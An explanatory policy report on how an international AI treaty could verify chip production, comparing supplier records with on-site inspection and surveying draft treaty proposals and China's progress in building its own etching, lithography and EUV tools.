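# AI treaty verification: from supplier chokepoints to inspection on national territory

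## What does it mean to verify chip production through suppliers or through inspection?

AI treaty verification is how states could check that other states are keeping an agreement to limit artificial intelligence. No such treaty is in force, but researchers have drafted several. Most of the drafts would limit or supervise AI chips, the processors that companies use to train and run large AI models. A state that joined such a treaty would want to know how many AI chips the others own and how many more they can make.

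Outsiders can learn what chips a state is able to make in two broad ways, through its suppliers or through inspection. If the state's fabs, the factories that make chips on silicon wafers, use foreign machines, the toolmakers know a good deal about those fabs from selling, installing and repairing the machines. Otherwise, inspectors can visit the fabs. The toolmakers' knowledge costs little to collect and requires no visit by a foreign official, but it covers only their own machines. Most of the leading toolmakers are American, Dutch or Japanese, and China is now building its own machines.

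### Why a treaty would count chips

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) recommend tracking AI chips rather than relying only on monitoring the data centres that house them. Developers are getting better at spreading one training run across many sites, so several modest data centres can act as one large one, and a determined state might hide some of them. New chips come out of a narrow supply chain that outsiders can monitor. Scher and Thiergart propose locating each chip once, either through declarations and inspections or at the fab, and then monitoring it with cameras or with hardware that reports its location.

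*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) shows how much a search for buildings can miss. Using public sources, the research group Epoch AI identified facilities that house 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch was looking only for large sites, so a fuller search would find more. But satellites reliably detect only facilities that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if every new chip goes straight from production to a monitored facility, the search for hidden chips has to succeed only once, at the start of the agreement.

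A treaty can count chips without banning them. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would let countries keep running existing AI services as long as supervisors could confirm that nobody was using the chips for prohibited training. The count of chips still has to keep up with new production, which depends on chipmaking tools. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore suggest tracking the tools as well as the chips, since covert fabs become more feasible as the computing power needed for a violation falls.

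### From wafer to AI chip

A chip starts as part of a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. In a chip factory, or fab, the wafer goes through hundreds of process steps on dozens of distinct machines, according to *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls*, an explainer from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. Those machines account for 70–80% of the $10–20 billion cost of a new fab.

The fab repeats most of the steps for each layer of the chip. A deposition tool lays a thin film of material on the wafer; Applied Materials, an American firm, is the largest maker of these tools. The fab then coats the film with photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical, and a lithography machine, or scanner, shines light through a mask that carries the pattern for that layer. The Dutch company ASML dominates this step. A developer fluid washes away the unwanted resist, and an etching tool cuts the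 exposed pattern into the film beneath. Lam Research, also American, leads in etching. Measurement tools, chiefly from the American firm KLA, check that the lines have the right width and that the new layer lines up with the last one.

When the layers are complete, a packaging plant cuts the wafer into separate chips. For an AI chip, it also mounts the processor next to high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed it data quickly. No single toolmaker dominates this stage. Disco of Japan leads in machines that thin and cut wafers, while Besi of the Netherlands and ASMPT, based in Singapore, are among the main suppliers of machines that join chips. But the packaging work itself is concentrated. Koopmanschap and Barten find that the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC has no rival of comparable scale or yield.

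### Immersion DUV and EUV

Scanners differ mainly in the light they use. An immersion DUV (deep-ultraviolet) scanner uses an argon fluoride laser with a wavelength of 193 nanometres and has a thin layer of water beneath the lens, according to Asia Times. The water lets the lens focus light from steeper angles than air would. An EUV (extreme-ultraviolet) scanner uses light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, which air and glass absorb, so the machine works in a vacuum and steers the light with mirrors. ASML is the only firm that sells EUV scanners, at up to nearly $400 million each. It also had 98.7% of the immersion DUV market in 2024, and Nikon had the rest, according to the AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*.

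A standard formula gives the finest pattern that a scanner can print in one exposure:

$$R = k_1 \frac{\lambda}{\mathrm{NA}}$$

Here $R$ is half the distance at which a pattern of parallel lines repeats, $\lambda$ is the wavelength, and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens can gather. The factor $k_1$ depends on the process and cannot go below 0.25. For immersion DUV, with an NA of 1.35, $R$ is at least about 36 nanometres, so the lines can repeat about every 72 nanometres at best. For a standard EUV scanner, with an NA of 0.33, they can repeat about every 20 nanometres.

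"7 nm" is the name of a generation of chips and no longer measures anything on them. The tightest wiring on a 7 nm-class chip repeats roughly every 40 nanometres, which is too fine for one immersion exposure. Multipatterning splits the pattern across several exposures. The fab first prints every other line, at a spacing of 80 nanometres, which an immersion scanner can manage. It etches those lines, coats the wafer again, and prints the missing lines in the gaps. Finer features need further rounds. Each round adds work on the scanner and the etching tools and another chance of misalignment, so multipatterning costs more and produces more errors than EUV, according to The Economist's *Has China obtained the world’s most important machine?* The method also has limits. SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, has tried to extend it to 5 nm but has apparently not reached a viable yield, by the AI Futures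 Project's account.

The distinction matters for a treaty because export controls have kept EUV scanners out of China since 2019, while Chinese fabs have bought many immersion scanners. China's output of AI chips therefore depends heavily on its immersion scanners.

### What a vendor learns, and what it does not

ASML continues to service its scanners after selling them, and it learns more about each machine at every stage. It employs around 10,000 customer support staff, who diagnose faults and plan maintenance and upgrades inside customers' fabs. ASML's *Field Service Engineer* notice, for a post in Guangzhou, shows that this work includes installation, qualification, repair and maintenance at customers' sites in China. From the sale, ASML knows the buyer, the model and the delivery address. Installation brings its engineers into the room where the machine stands, and calibration shows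 them how accurately it prints. Repairs show how hard the fab is running the machine, and software updates give ASML a record of its configuration.

*Lithography War* (@lithos_graphein, 2026), by a pseudonymous engineer with 30 years in the field, describes a stream of machine data from immersion scanners that even the fabs running them cannot see. *光刻机巨头：就算我们切断维护服务，中国晶圆厂仍能正常运转* (王, 2026), published by the Chinese news site Guancha, reports a similar point from ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, who told an American audience that a company knows accurately how its machines are running only if it maintains them itself.

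The most detailed public account of such oversight concerns EUV machines. In 2026 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, asked ASML whether one of its EUV machines had reached China. ASML answered with a document, which Bloomberg reviewed and TechSpot's *The Trump administration suspects an ASML chipmaking machine made it into China* (2026) summarises. The document lists 314 EUV machines in use and 26 retired, none of them in China. ASML says it can automatically detect a lost connection or abnormal behaviour anywhere in the EUV fleet, and that customers cannot move a machine without its help. Nobody has published evidence against these claims.

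These assurances cover only whole machines. Silicon Canals observes that ASML's remote monitoring should catch a missing scanner but might not catch a component that travels through another supplier. China's prototype EUV machine reportedly contains parts from older ASML scanners and other parts that buyers obtained second-hand through chains of intermediary companies. ASML's statements about EUV also don't apply to immersion DUV scanners, whose ownership is harder to trace. IAPS reports that Huawei has used networks of affiliated companies to acquire immersion scanners. In such cases, the vendor's records may correctly name the buyer but misidentify who benefits. If the owner later resells the machine and hires someone else to maintain it, the records go out of date even if no one falsified them.

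A vendor also can't directly see what chips its machines are making. The pattern comes from the mask, which the chipmaker supplies and can change between batches, so the same immersion scanner can print phone processors in the morning and AI chips in the afternoon. Data on alignment, wear and hours of use measure how much a fab is printing, but someone has to examine its masks, production records or finished chips to identify what it is making.

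A treaty body could use a supplier's commercial records only if the supplier or its government agreed to hand them over. The inspected state would also have to trust a foreign firm's account of the state's own factories.

### One fab, two counts

Supplier-based verification uses foreign suppliers' records of sales, installation and service to infer a state's capacity to make chips. Territorial inspection uses the state's declarations and access for inspectors to verify all relevant activity in the state, whoever supplied the equipment.

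Suppose a fab has twelve immersion scanners, ten imported from one vendor and two built domestically. The vendor's records may cover the ten in detail, down to the hours each has run, but they contain nothing about the other two, because the vendor never sold, installed or repaired them.

The error carries over into the estimate of chip output, since each wafer has to pass under a scanner many times. A modern immersion scanner handles about 330 wafers an hour, according to Asia Times, or about 238,000 exposures in thirty days of nonstop use. Suppose, for illustration, that each wafer needs thirty immersion exposures. Ten scanners could then process at most about 79,000 wafers a month, and twelve could process about 95,000. Real fabs fall well short of both figures, but a verifier who counted only ten of the twelve scanners would still miss a sixth of the capacity. If the two home-built scanners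 worked at half speed, the verifier would miss one eleventh. Even a poor scanner helps the fab, which can use it for the coarser layers and keep the imported machines for the finest ones.

Now suppose the state declares ten scanners. The declaration matches the vendor's records but omits the two scanners the state built itself. Inspectors who walked through the fab would find all twelve, and could also check operating logs and finished chips. However, they would need the state's consent and a way to protect the fab's trade secrets, and they would see only the buildings they entered. If the state had put its two home-built scanners in an unlisted building across town, inspectors at the declared fab would also have found only ten.

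The supplier's records still have some value under territorial inspection. Inspectors can use them to look for ten serial numbers, and a state that declared nine scanners would have to explain the tenth. The records also set a minimum for the count, though the actual total rises further above it with each machine the state builds itself.

### Denying a tool, observing it and bargaining with it

Control of the supply chain for chipmaking tools has at least three uses, though people often discuss it as a single asset. A government can deny a state the tools, observe where the tools are and how their owners run them, or bargain by offering to supply or service them in return for something else, such as access for inspectors.

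Export controls are the legal means of denial. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security decides which exports need a licence. *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), sorts the rules by what triggers them. Some apply to the item, such as an EUV scanner or an advanced etching tool. Others apply to the buyer, and exporters need a licence to supply firms on the Entity List, such as Huawei and the Chinese toolmaker Naura. A third group applies to the use, so an ordinary component may need a licence if it will help to make advanced chips in China. A fourth covers services by American people and companies. The Foreign Direct Product Rule extends American law to goods that other countries make with American technology or software. In December 2024 the United States expanded it to cover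 foreign chipmaking tools that contain any American-origin chip. Allies such as the Netherlands and Japan license exports under their own laws, but none has a real equivalent of the Foreign Direct Product Rule.

When export controls completely deny a country a tool, other countries also learn something about what it can make. If no EUV scanner has entered China and China has not built a working one, then no Chinese fab is making chips that require EUV, and inspectors don't need to visit to confirm this. IAPS also credits the controls with a large effect on quantity, and estimates China's 2026 production of AI chips at only 1–2% of what American companies produce.

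A vendor can observe a tool, though, only if the tool is there and the vendor still services it, so denying sales and servicing can reduce observation. The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, would end both the sale and the servicing of immersion scanners in China. Fouquet argues that the machines would not necessarily stop. ASML would lose control over them, and other firms would take over the maintenance, as has already happened with some other toolmakers' equipment. Fouquet has an interest here, since DUV-related exports to China brought in about a third of ASML's revenue in 2025. Paul Triolo, an American expert cited by BusinessLIVE (2024), expected a decline over weeks or months, because the specialised lenses and lasers have no known substitutes. The two views are compatible, since a fab's output could fall over months even if the vendor immediately lost its ability to observe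 the fab.

Bargaining works only if the other side still wants the tool and the holder is willing to give it up. *The Closing Window* (2026) recommends that governments allow chipmaking equipment only into jurisdictions likely to comply with a future verification regime, which would make access a condition of supply. A government that will never sell, or that already sells freely, has no leverage under such a scheme. The value of the offer also depends on the buyer's alternatives. A July 2026 report carried by Euronext says that the first immersion scanner from the Chinese toolmaker Aishengna still needs improvement, but that Chinese chipmakers may accept the weaker machine if the alternative is a foreign one whose servicing the United States could later block.

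## How do current AI treaty proposals depend on a few suppliers?

Most AI treaty proposals assume that advanced chips come from a few places. Verifiers would then have few fabs to watch, and a state that wanted to build a secret fab would have to buy its tools from firms that other governments can observe or control.

A state with a complete domestic toolchain would take away the second advantage, because its own firms would build, install and repair every machine its fabs need. No country has such a toolchain today, and even the United States imports its most advanced scanners. But imagining one is a useful way to test which of the proposed measures depend on suppliers and which would work without them.

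### Following chips out of the fab

Scher and Thiergart estimate that fewer than 20 fabs make cutting-edge AI chips. Under their scheme, the owners would register these fabs with a central verifier, and every firm in the supply chain would document where it stored components and who received them.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, proposes a similar system in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under Article VI of this draft treaty, a Coalition Technical Body would coordinate the monitoring of processors and high-bandwidth memory from fabrication through testing, packaging and assembly, until the finished chips reach a declared data centre. MIRI notes in its commentary that most AI chips are made with versions of TSMC's 5 nm process, probably at only two or three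 plants, and that two or three companies dominate high-bandwidth memory. It acknowledges that China has its own emerging supply chain, but still considers existing production feasible to monitor.

This kind of tracking doesn't depend on who built the chipmaking tools. Inspectors can follow a chip from a known fab to a data centre whether a Dutch or a Chinese scanner printed it. They can also recognise an AI chip by its large amount of high-bandwidth memory and its circuits for matrix multiplication, the main calculation in AI. Today's number of fabs is less dependable, though, because a state that made its own tools could add fabs without any foreign firm hearing about it.

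Verifiers therefore also need a way to find fabs. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 University of Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, suggests tracking specialised equipment such as EUV machines to identify every relevant fab. Tracking EUV machines alone would be enough only if every relevant fab used them and ASML had sold them all. Chinese fabs already make 7 nm-class chips with immersion scanners instead, and ASML's sales would no longer account for every EUV machine if a state built a working one of its own.

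Harack and colleagues try to make their conclusions robust by assuming the worst on four points: developers can spread training across many sites, algorithms improve quickly, militaries and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work, and a treaty has to cover even that work. They do not assume that a state can make its own chipmaking tools, and they count the dominance of ASML and TSMC among their reasons for optimism. This omission weakens their report less than it might, because they leave the chip supply chain largely to other researchers. Their main scheme checks what chips are computing inside data centres, and it would work the same way with chips from any fab the verifiers knew about.

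### Controlling who gets the tools

Some of the earlier proposals looked for evidence at the border. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten ways to detect violations, five of which need little or no cooperation from the suspected state. One is to search customs data for unexplained movements of AI hardware, equipment or raw materials. The paper cites as a precedent Blue Lantern, a US State Department programme that checks the buyers of American defence exports before and after delivery. It also notes that a state could avoid detection through customs data by making chips locally. If the state also made its own chipmaking machines, those wouldn't cross a border either.

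*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) considers a hypothetical agreement under which each state would tell an international organisation the location, specifications and unique identifiers of its advanced AI chips and of the machines that make them. Because this duty falls on the state that has the machines, it would cover machines built domestically as well as imported ones, though someone would still have to check the declarations.

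MIRI's Article VI goes further and regulates sales. It treats tools more strictly than chips:

- Sales of AI chips within or between member states have a presumption of approval, and the technical body tracks them.
- Sales of tools for making AI chips have no such presumption. Each one needs the consensus of an Executive Council, which would weigh the risk that the buyer might divert the tool or leave the treaty.
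- Sales of either to non-members have a presumption of denial.

MIRI reasons that AI chips are typically useful for only a few years, while a fab can keep producing them for many more. A state could join the treaty, buy tools, build up its fabs and then withdraw.

The Executive Council would begin with two members, the United States and China, so each would have a veto. The rule covers domestic as well as international sales. Read literally, a Chinese toolmaker could not sell an etching tool for AI chips to a Chinese fab without American consent, and Applied Materials could not sell a deposition tool to an American fab without China's.

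On paper, MIRI's draft treaty already covers domestic toolmakers, but their domestic sales would be harder to detect than sales across a border. When ASML ships a scanner to Shanghai, the Dutch government issues a licence, customs officers in two countries record the shipment, and the seller and buyer keep separate accounts. When a Chinese firm sells a scanner to a fab in Shanghai, all the records are in China. A chipmaker that built a tool for its own use might not make a sale or transfer.

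Article VI has another gap, which matters even with today's suppliers. It lets member states trade in tools for making advanced chips other than AI chips, but an immersion scanner can print both kinds. Whether states could trade such a scanner would depend on definitions that MIRI leaves to a future annex. Article VI also requires no register of tools, whereas Article V gives states 120 days to submit a register of their larger clusters of AI chips, with serial numbers where available, and requires an update at least every 90 days.

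Scher and Thiergart also favour shared export controls on chipmaking equipment, mainly to keep the number of chipmaking countries small so that fewer governments would have to admit inspectors. They acknowledge that wider controls on semiconductors could speed up China's own chip production, and say the size of this effect is unclear.

### Could a state build a fab in secret?

Scher and Thiergart rate how feasible each verification measure would be if governments felt as much urgency as the United States did after the attacks of 11 September 2001. A "high" rating means they know of no major technical obstacle. A "medium" rating means some innovation is needed, but fewer than 200 experts could probably achieve it in a year.

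Scher and Thiergart give a high rating to inspecting fabs and to using satellites, informants and other intelligence to find unregistered ones. They estimate that each would take less than a year to prepare. They give a medium rating to tracking raw materials and components, from EUV machines to parts for clean rooms, and estimate that this would take one to three years. They made these estimates quickly and have low confidence in most of them.

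They are optimistic about finding secret fabs because such fabs are hard to build. "Covertly building a chip supply chain appears very difficult," they write, and whistleblower programmes might be enough to expose an attempt. They add that supply-chain tracking would become less effective if other ways of making chips became viable, a prospect they find especially worrying if highly capable AI systems help to develop those methods.

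A complete domestic toolchain would make covert chip production easier, even without a new way of making chips. The state would have built its supply chain openly for its ordinary chip industry and would only have to hide a small part of it. Its toolmakers could build a few extra machines of each type, and its existing fabs could lend the staff. Scher and Thiergart suggest monitoring the hundreds to thousands of experts who could contribute to frontier AI or advanced chips. A state with its own toolmakers would have more such experts to choose from, and foreign service engineers would no longer be in its fabs to notice anything unusual.

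Koopmanschap and Barten argue more firmly than Scher and Thiergart that covert fabs cannot make frontier AI chips today, because such a fab would be too large and complex to hide. They expect this to remain true for the next few years. But a smaller and simpler fab would be enough if a violation needed less computing power.

The proposals differ on how much computing power they would permit. MIRI's draft would prohibit training runs of more than $10^{24}$ operations. Two of the other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set the limit at $10^{27}$, a thousand times higher. By MIRI's calculation, 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips could reach $10^{24}$ operations in two years. Reaching $10^{27}$ in the same time would take about 16,000 chips.

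Suppose, for illustration, that a secret fab gets 30 working AI chips from each wafer, and that each chip is a third as powerful as an H100. One wafer then supplies the equivalent of ten H100s:

$$\frac{16}{10} \approx 2 \text{ wafers} \qquad\qquad \frac{16{,}000}{10} = 1{,}600 \text{ wafers}$$

Two wafers would be enough to break the stricter limit, and 1,600 to break the looser one. At the thirty immersion exposures per wafer assumed earlier, 1,600 wafers need 48,000 exposures. That would take a modern scanner about six days, and a home-built scanner at a tenth of the speed about two months.

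These are best cases for the cheater, but they suggest that a shortage of scanner time wouldn't stop a small secret fab. The fab would still need a working scanner, dozens of other machines, a supply of high-bandwidth memory, a packaging line and a process good enough to produce working chips. Today, a state would have to get much of this from foreign firms. A state with a complete domestic toolchain could get the machines at home, which would remove much of the difficulty that Koopmanschap and Barten rely on.

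Algorithmic progress makes the problem worse. MIRI's draft treaty cites an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a training run that needs 10,000 H100s today would need about 1,100 in two years. MIRI therefore proposes restricting AI research as well as chips.

Koopmanschap and Barten reply that even a small fab is larger and easier to find than the data centre that would use its chips, so the search for hidden data centres would fail first. That seems right for a fab in its own building. But a state could also make AI chips in a fab it had declared as a maker of phone processors, and satellite images would show nothing unusual. Even if covert fabs can't make frontier chips, they might still make weaker ones, and a state could make up for slower chips by using more of them.

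### Halting production

If verifiers can't track the chips from a fab, Article VI requires it to stop making AI chips until the technical body accepts the fab's monitoring. Koopmanschap and Barten rely on the same fallback. They consider it feasible because the world has only a handful of advanced fabs, packaging plants, memory makers and EUV suppliers.

Article VI would also let the Executive Council cap annual AI chip production. The cap would allow for replacements and modest growth, but would prevent a state from stockpiling chips before leaving the treaty. If tracking proved impossible everywhere, MIRI suggests that states could ban new AI chip production. Even then, someone would have to check that fabs had closed or were making only other kinds of chips.

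Foreign suppliers make a halt easier to enforce. They can withhold parts and servicing from a fab that keeps running, and data from their machines may show whether the fab's scanners are idle. If the fab used only domestic tools, inspectors would have to confirm the halt themselves. An order to stop has no effect on a fab that the verifiers don't know about.

### What would still work

| Measure | Proposed by | With a complete domestic toolchain | Reason |
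|---|---|---|---|
| Following chips from a known fab to a data centre | Scher and Thiergart; MIRI's draft treaty; Koopmanschap and Barten | Unaffected | Inspectors track the chips, whoever made the tools |
| Satellite searches for fabs | Scher and Thiergart; Wasil and colleagues | Unaffected | The buildings look the same from above |
| Fab inspection | Scher and Thiergart; Harack and colleagues; Wasil and colleagues | Weakened | Inspectors have no foreign sales records to compare with what they find |
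| Approval of tool sales | MIRI's draft treaty | Weakened | The state controls all the records of a domestic sale |
| Halting production | MIRI's draft treaty; Koopmanschap and Barten | Weakened | Foreign suppliers cannot withhold parts or servicing |
| Finding fabs through ASML's EUV machines | Harack and colleagues | Lost | ASML has no records of machines that the state built |
| Finding tool purchases in customs data | Wasil and colleagues | Lost | The tools never cross a border |

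### What inspectors would have to prove

Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals and find that three already include fab inspections: those of Wasil and colleagues, Harack and colleagues, and Scher and Thiergart. They don't count MIRI's draft among the three, but its Article VI requires fab monitoring and leaves the methods to an annex. Only two of the eight include export controls on fab equipment, while six include some tracking of chip production.

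A domestic toolchain would therefore mainly change what inspectors have to prove, rather than whether they are needed. Scher and Thiergart propose that inspectors check that a fab has its declared capacity, builds any agreed security features into its chips, and makes and ships nothing without authorisation. Inspectors can do much of this at the fab by counting tools, auditing stocks and interviewing employees. These checks test whether the state's declaration is correct.

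The declaration also has to be complete, leaving out nothing relevant. Foreign suppliers' records help check this because the inspected state doesn't control them. When the toolmaker and the fab are both domestic, the sales records, the fab's inventory and the state's declaration can all omit the same machines and still agree.

A state can't easily show inspectors that it has no fabs other than the ones they have seen. Harack and colleagues describe a similar problem with personnel, where a state would have to prove that nobody outside the declared group is working on a project.

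The proposals offer little on how to solve this for chipmaking tools. Scher and Thiergart include chip supply chain tracking among the measures governments need to start early, but leave the details to later work. Koopmanschap and Barten assess only whether enforcement is technically feasible, and do not model how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement.

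## How far has China replaced foreign chipmaking tools?

Chinese-made tools are common in etching and deposition, less common in measurement, and still rare in immersion lithography. Chinese toolmakers supplied 35% of the equipment that Chinese fabs bought in 2025, up from about 10% three years earlier, according to industry association figures in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*. Since the end of 2025, Chinese fabs that add capacity have had to buy at least half of the new equipment from Chinese firms, and foreign toolmakers would have no sales records for that half.

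The table below uses Tom's Hardware's figures, except for photoresist, where the estimate is the AI Futures Project's.

| Step or input | Chinese share | What foreign suppliers can still observe |
|---|---|---|
| Etching and deposition | Over 40% of purchases in 2025 | Their own machines, probably still more than half of those in use |
| Measurement | 25% of purchases in 2025 | Most machines |
| Lithography of all kinds | 18% of purchases in 2025, mostly for older chips and packaging | Most machines, and nearly all the advanced ones |
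| Immersion DUV scanners | About five machines planned for 2026 | Nearly the whole fleet |
| Photoresist for DUV lithography | Below 1% | Nearly all sales |

Most of these figures are shares of new purchases. Fabs keep their machines for years, so Chinese-made tools probably account for a smaller share of the machines in use.

### Etching, deposition and measurement

Naura makes both etching and deposition tools, while AMEC is best known for etching and Piotech for deposition. Naura was the world's fifth-largest toolmaker by sales in 2025, ahead of KLA, and it has orders into 2027. Its revenue was 27.1 billion yuan in the first three quarters of 2025, compared with 6.05 billion in all of 2020. SiCarrier, a Shenzhen firm with close links to Huawei, showed about 30 tools at a trade fair in March 2025, including machines for etching, deposition and measurement.

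The memory maker YMTC got roughly half of its equipment from American suppliers before US restrictions hit it in 2022. It is now moving towards fabs with mostly Chinese tools, according to TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026).

In March 2026, leaders of China's chip industry, including a co-founder of SMIC and the heads of YMTC and Naura, called the country's chipmaking tool industry "small, fragmented, and weak".

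Losing track of etching tools matters less to a verifier than losing track of scanners. As long as nearly all of China's immersion scanners come from ASML, a verifier can use the company's records to work out an upper limit on China's output of advanced chips, however many of the etching tools are Chinese. A fab can also go unnoticed by every foreign toolmaker only if it has no foreign machines or bought them second-hand.

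### Dry scanners and SMEE's 90%

Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), founded in 2002, is China's oldest maker of lithography machines. It has mainly sold dry scanners, which have air between the lens and the wafer and print the coarser layers of a chip.

In November 2026 SMEE exhibited models of two new dry scanners, one using 365-nanometre (i-line) light and the other using 248-nanometre light from a krypton fluoride (KrF) laser. SMEE said that Chinese firms supplied more than 90% of the scanners' key components. It also said that its machines had processed over ten million wafers on the production lines of leading Chinese chipmakers and were available more than 92% of the time, according to Shanghai Securities News's *重大突破！我国新一代光刻机模型亮相* (2026).

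The 90% figure does not apply to immersion scanners, which need a different laser and much better lenses. English-language coverage can obscure this. For example, DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026) gives the figure for SMEE's "front-end systems", meaning machines that work on wafers before packaging, which would include immersion scanners. SMEE has not explained whether it counts components by number or by value. A scanner with 90% Chinese parts still depends on foreign suppliers for the other 10%.

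SMEE's account is more favourable than the AI Futures Project's from five months earlier. The project found that SMEE had sustained sales only of i-line machines, and that chipmakers used its products mostly for packaging. SMEE earned about $50 million from an earlier KrF scanner in the early 2010s before discontinuing it. However, a small fleet could process ten million wafers. A scanner that handles 150 wafers an hour for 92% of the year processes about 1.2 million a year, so four could pass ten million in a little over two years, assuming that SMEE counts a wafer each time it goes through a machine.

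With even a few of these scanners in use, foreign vendors no longer see all the lithography in Chinese fabs. The work they miss is mostly coarse patterning, which isn't enough by itself for a fab to make advanced chips.

### The first Chinese immersion scanners

China's more advanced scanners came from Yuliangsheng, a SiCarrier affiliate founded in 2022. SMIC began testing Yuliangsheng's immersion scanner in 2025. The Financial Times compared the machine with ASML's NXT:1950i, a model from the late 2000s. Yuliangsheng had reportedly delivered three machines for testing by the end of 2025, though nobody has officially confirmed this.

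On 27 July 2026, The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had begun manufacturing immersion scanners. The company planned to build about five in 2026 and about twenty in 2027. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026), identified it as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group. Aishengna has two state-owned shareholders and seven billion yuan in registered capital, and has absorbed teams from Yuliangsheng and SMEE. Its first customers were to be the large chipmakers SMIC and Hua Hong and the memory maker CXMT.

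Reports differ on whether the customers have received their machines. Reuters' source expected more testing, and The Information's sources expected deliveries later in 2026. DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) stated on 30 July that Aishengna had already delivered the first five. In September, TrendForce still described the five machines as planned. By early December no public report had settled the question, and nobody had published yields, production speeds or evidence of a chip made with one of the machines. Aishengna has no website and has disclosed nothing about its operations.

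Five scanners would equal less than 4% of the roughly 130 immersion machines ASML deploys in a typical year, and twenty would equal about 15%. JP Morgan's analysts wrote that producing a handful of machines is different from producing machines fit for high-volume manufacturing, which must stay accurate, fast and reliable over thousands of wafers.

The Chinese machines still need foreign parts. Many critical components come from Japan, and Tom's Hardware attributes the low target for 2026 to delays in their supply. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that the leading Chinese scanner uses lenses that the German firm Zeiss sells only to ASML. If those lenses came from old ASML machines, the number China can find limits how many of these scanners it can build. Component makers might therefore notice some of China's production, but a lens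 maker would not know that a lens it sold to ASML years ago is now in a Chinese machine.

Meanwhile, foreign vendors are still selling China machines that they can observe. China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024, by the AI Futures Project's count. ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its sales in 2026 and expects demand from new Chinese fabs to continue into 2027 (Zhang, 2026, *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*). Even if Aishengna meets its targets, its 25 machines will be a small part of China's fleet at the end of 2027.

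### Photoresist

Chinese firms have made the least progress in some materials. The AI Futures Project puts their share of photoresist below 1% for both KrF scanners and argon fluoride (ArF) scanners, which include immersion machines. Much of the rest comes from Japan.

This dependence lets foreign suppliers estimate a fab's production from its resist purchases. Each exposure needs fresh resist, so purchases rise with output whether the scanner came from ASML or Aishengna. The estimate is rough because fabs can hold stocks or buy through intermediaries, and suppliers can't tell from resist sales which chips a fab is making. They would also lose this information if Chinese chemical firms caught up.

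### The EUV prototype

China has at least one EUV prototype, which a team in Shenzhen completed in early 2025. Reuters reported in December 2025 that the machine filled nearly an entire factory floor and could generate EUV light but had not made a working chip. The government wants it to produce chips by 2028, but people close to the project told Reuters that 2030 was more realistic. No report since December 2025 describes a working chip from the machine. In October 2026 Richard Yu, who heads Huawei's consumer business, confirmed that China was developing EUV lithography, according to WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026).

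One difficulty is making enough light, because a weaker source takes longer to expose each wafer. ASML's production machines have sources of roughly 600 watts. A group at the Harbin Institute of Technology has reached about 100 watts. In October 2026 the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex unveiled a 15-watt source with a claimed 90% domestic parts. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, estimates that mass production of the light source alone is three to five years away. A complete machine also needs mirrors, stages that position the wafer to within nanometres, and years of adjustment in a working fab.

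In *China’s EUV goals not likely this decade* (The Star, 2026), Ahn Jin-ho, a materials scientist at Hanyang University in South Korea, said that China might manage a one-off demonstration but was unlikely to have a high-volume system within ten years. *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) also quotes Ahn, who suspects that China publicises prototypes to persuade the United States and its allies that export restrictions are pointless.

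### A forecast from ASML's history

The most detailed public forecast of Chinese lithography appeared in June 2026, a month before the news about Aishengna. The AI Futures Project wrote it with The Substrate, a publication that covers China's chip supply chain. It estimates when Chinese machines will enter large-scale commercial use, meaning that fabs use them to make chips in volume. To count, immersion DUV machines must be able to make 7 nm chips, and EUV machines 5 nm chips.

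The calculation takes the time that the rest of the world needed to get from one stage to another and adds it to the year in which China reached the earlier stage:

$$\text{forecast year} = \text{Chinese start} + (\text{foreign finish} - \text{foreign start})$$

The industry method starts from when a whole industry began its effort, while the product method starts from the ASML machine most like China's best current one. The forecasters ran each method twice, with different dates, to get an early and a late result.

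| Milestone and method | Foreign start and finish | Gap in years | Chinese start | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUV, industry | First DUV research tool (1988) to TSMC's 7 nm production (2018) | 30 | SMEE's founding (2002) | 2032 |
| DUV, industry | ASML's first KrF scanner (1991) to TSMC's 7 nm production (2018) | 27 | SMEE's first KrF scanner (2011) | 2038 |
| DUV, product | Comparable ASML machine (2007) to ASML's first 7 nm-capable scanner (2015) | 8 | Yuliangsheng's prototype (2025) | 2033 |
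| DUV, product | Comparable ASML machine (2007) to TSMC's 7 nm production (2018) | 11 | Yuliangsheng's prototype (2025) | 2036 |
| EUV, industry | American-led research consortium (1997) to TSMC's 5 nm production (2020) | 23 | "Made in China 2025" plan (2015) | 2038 |
| EUV, industry | Same | 23 | Start of a serious commercial effort (2021) | 2044 |
| EUV, product | ASML demonstration machine (2008) to TSMC's 5 nm production (2020) | 12 | Shenzhen prototype (2025) | 2037 |
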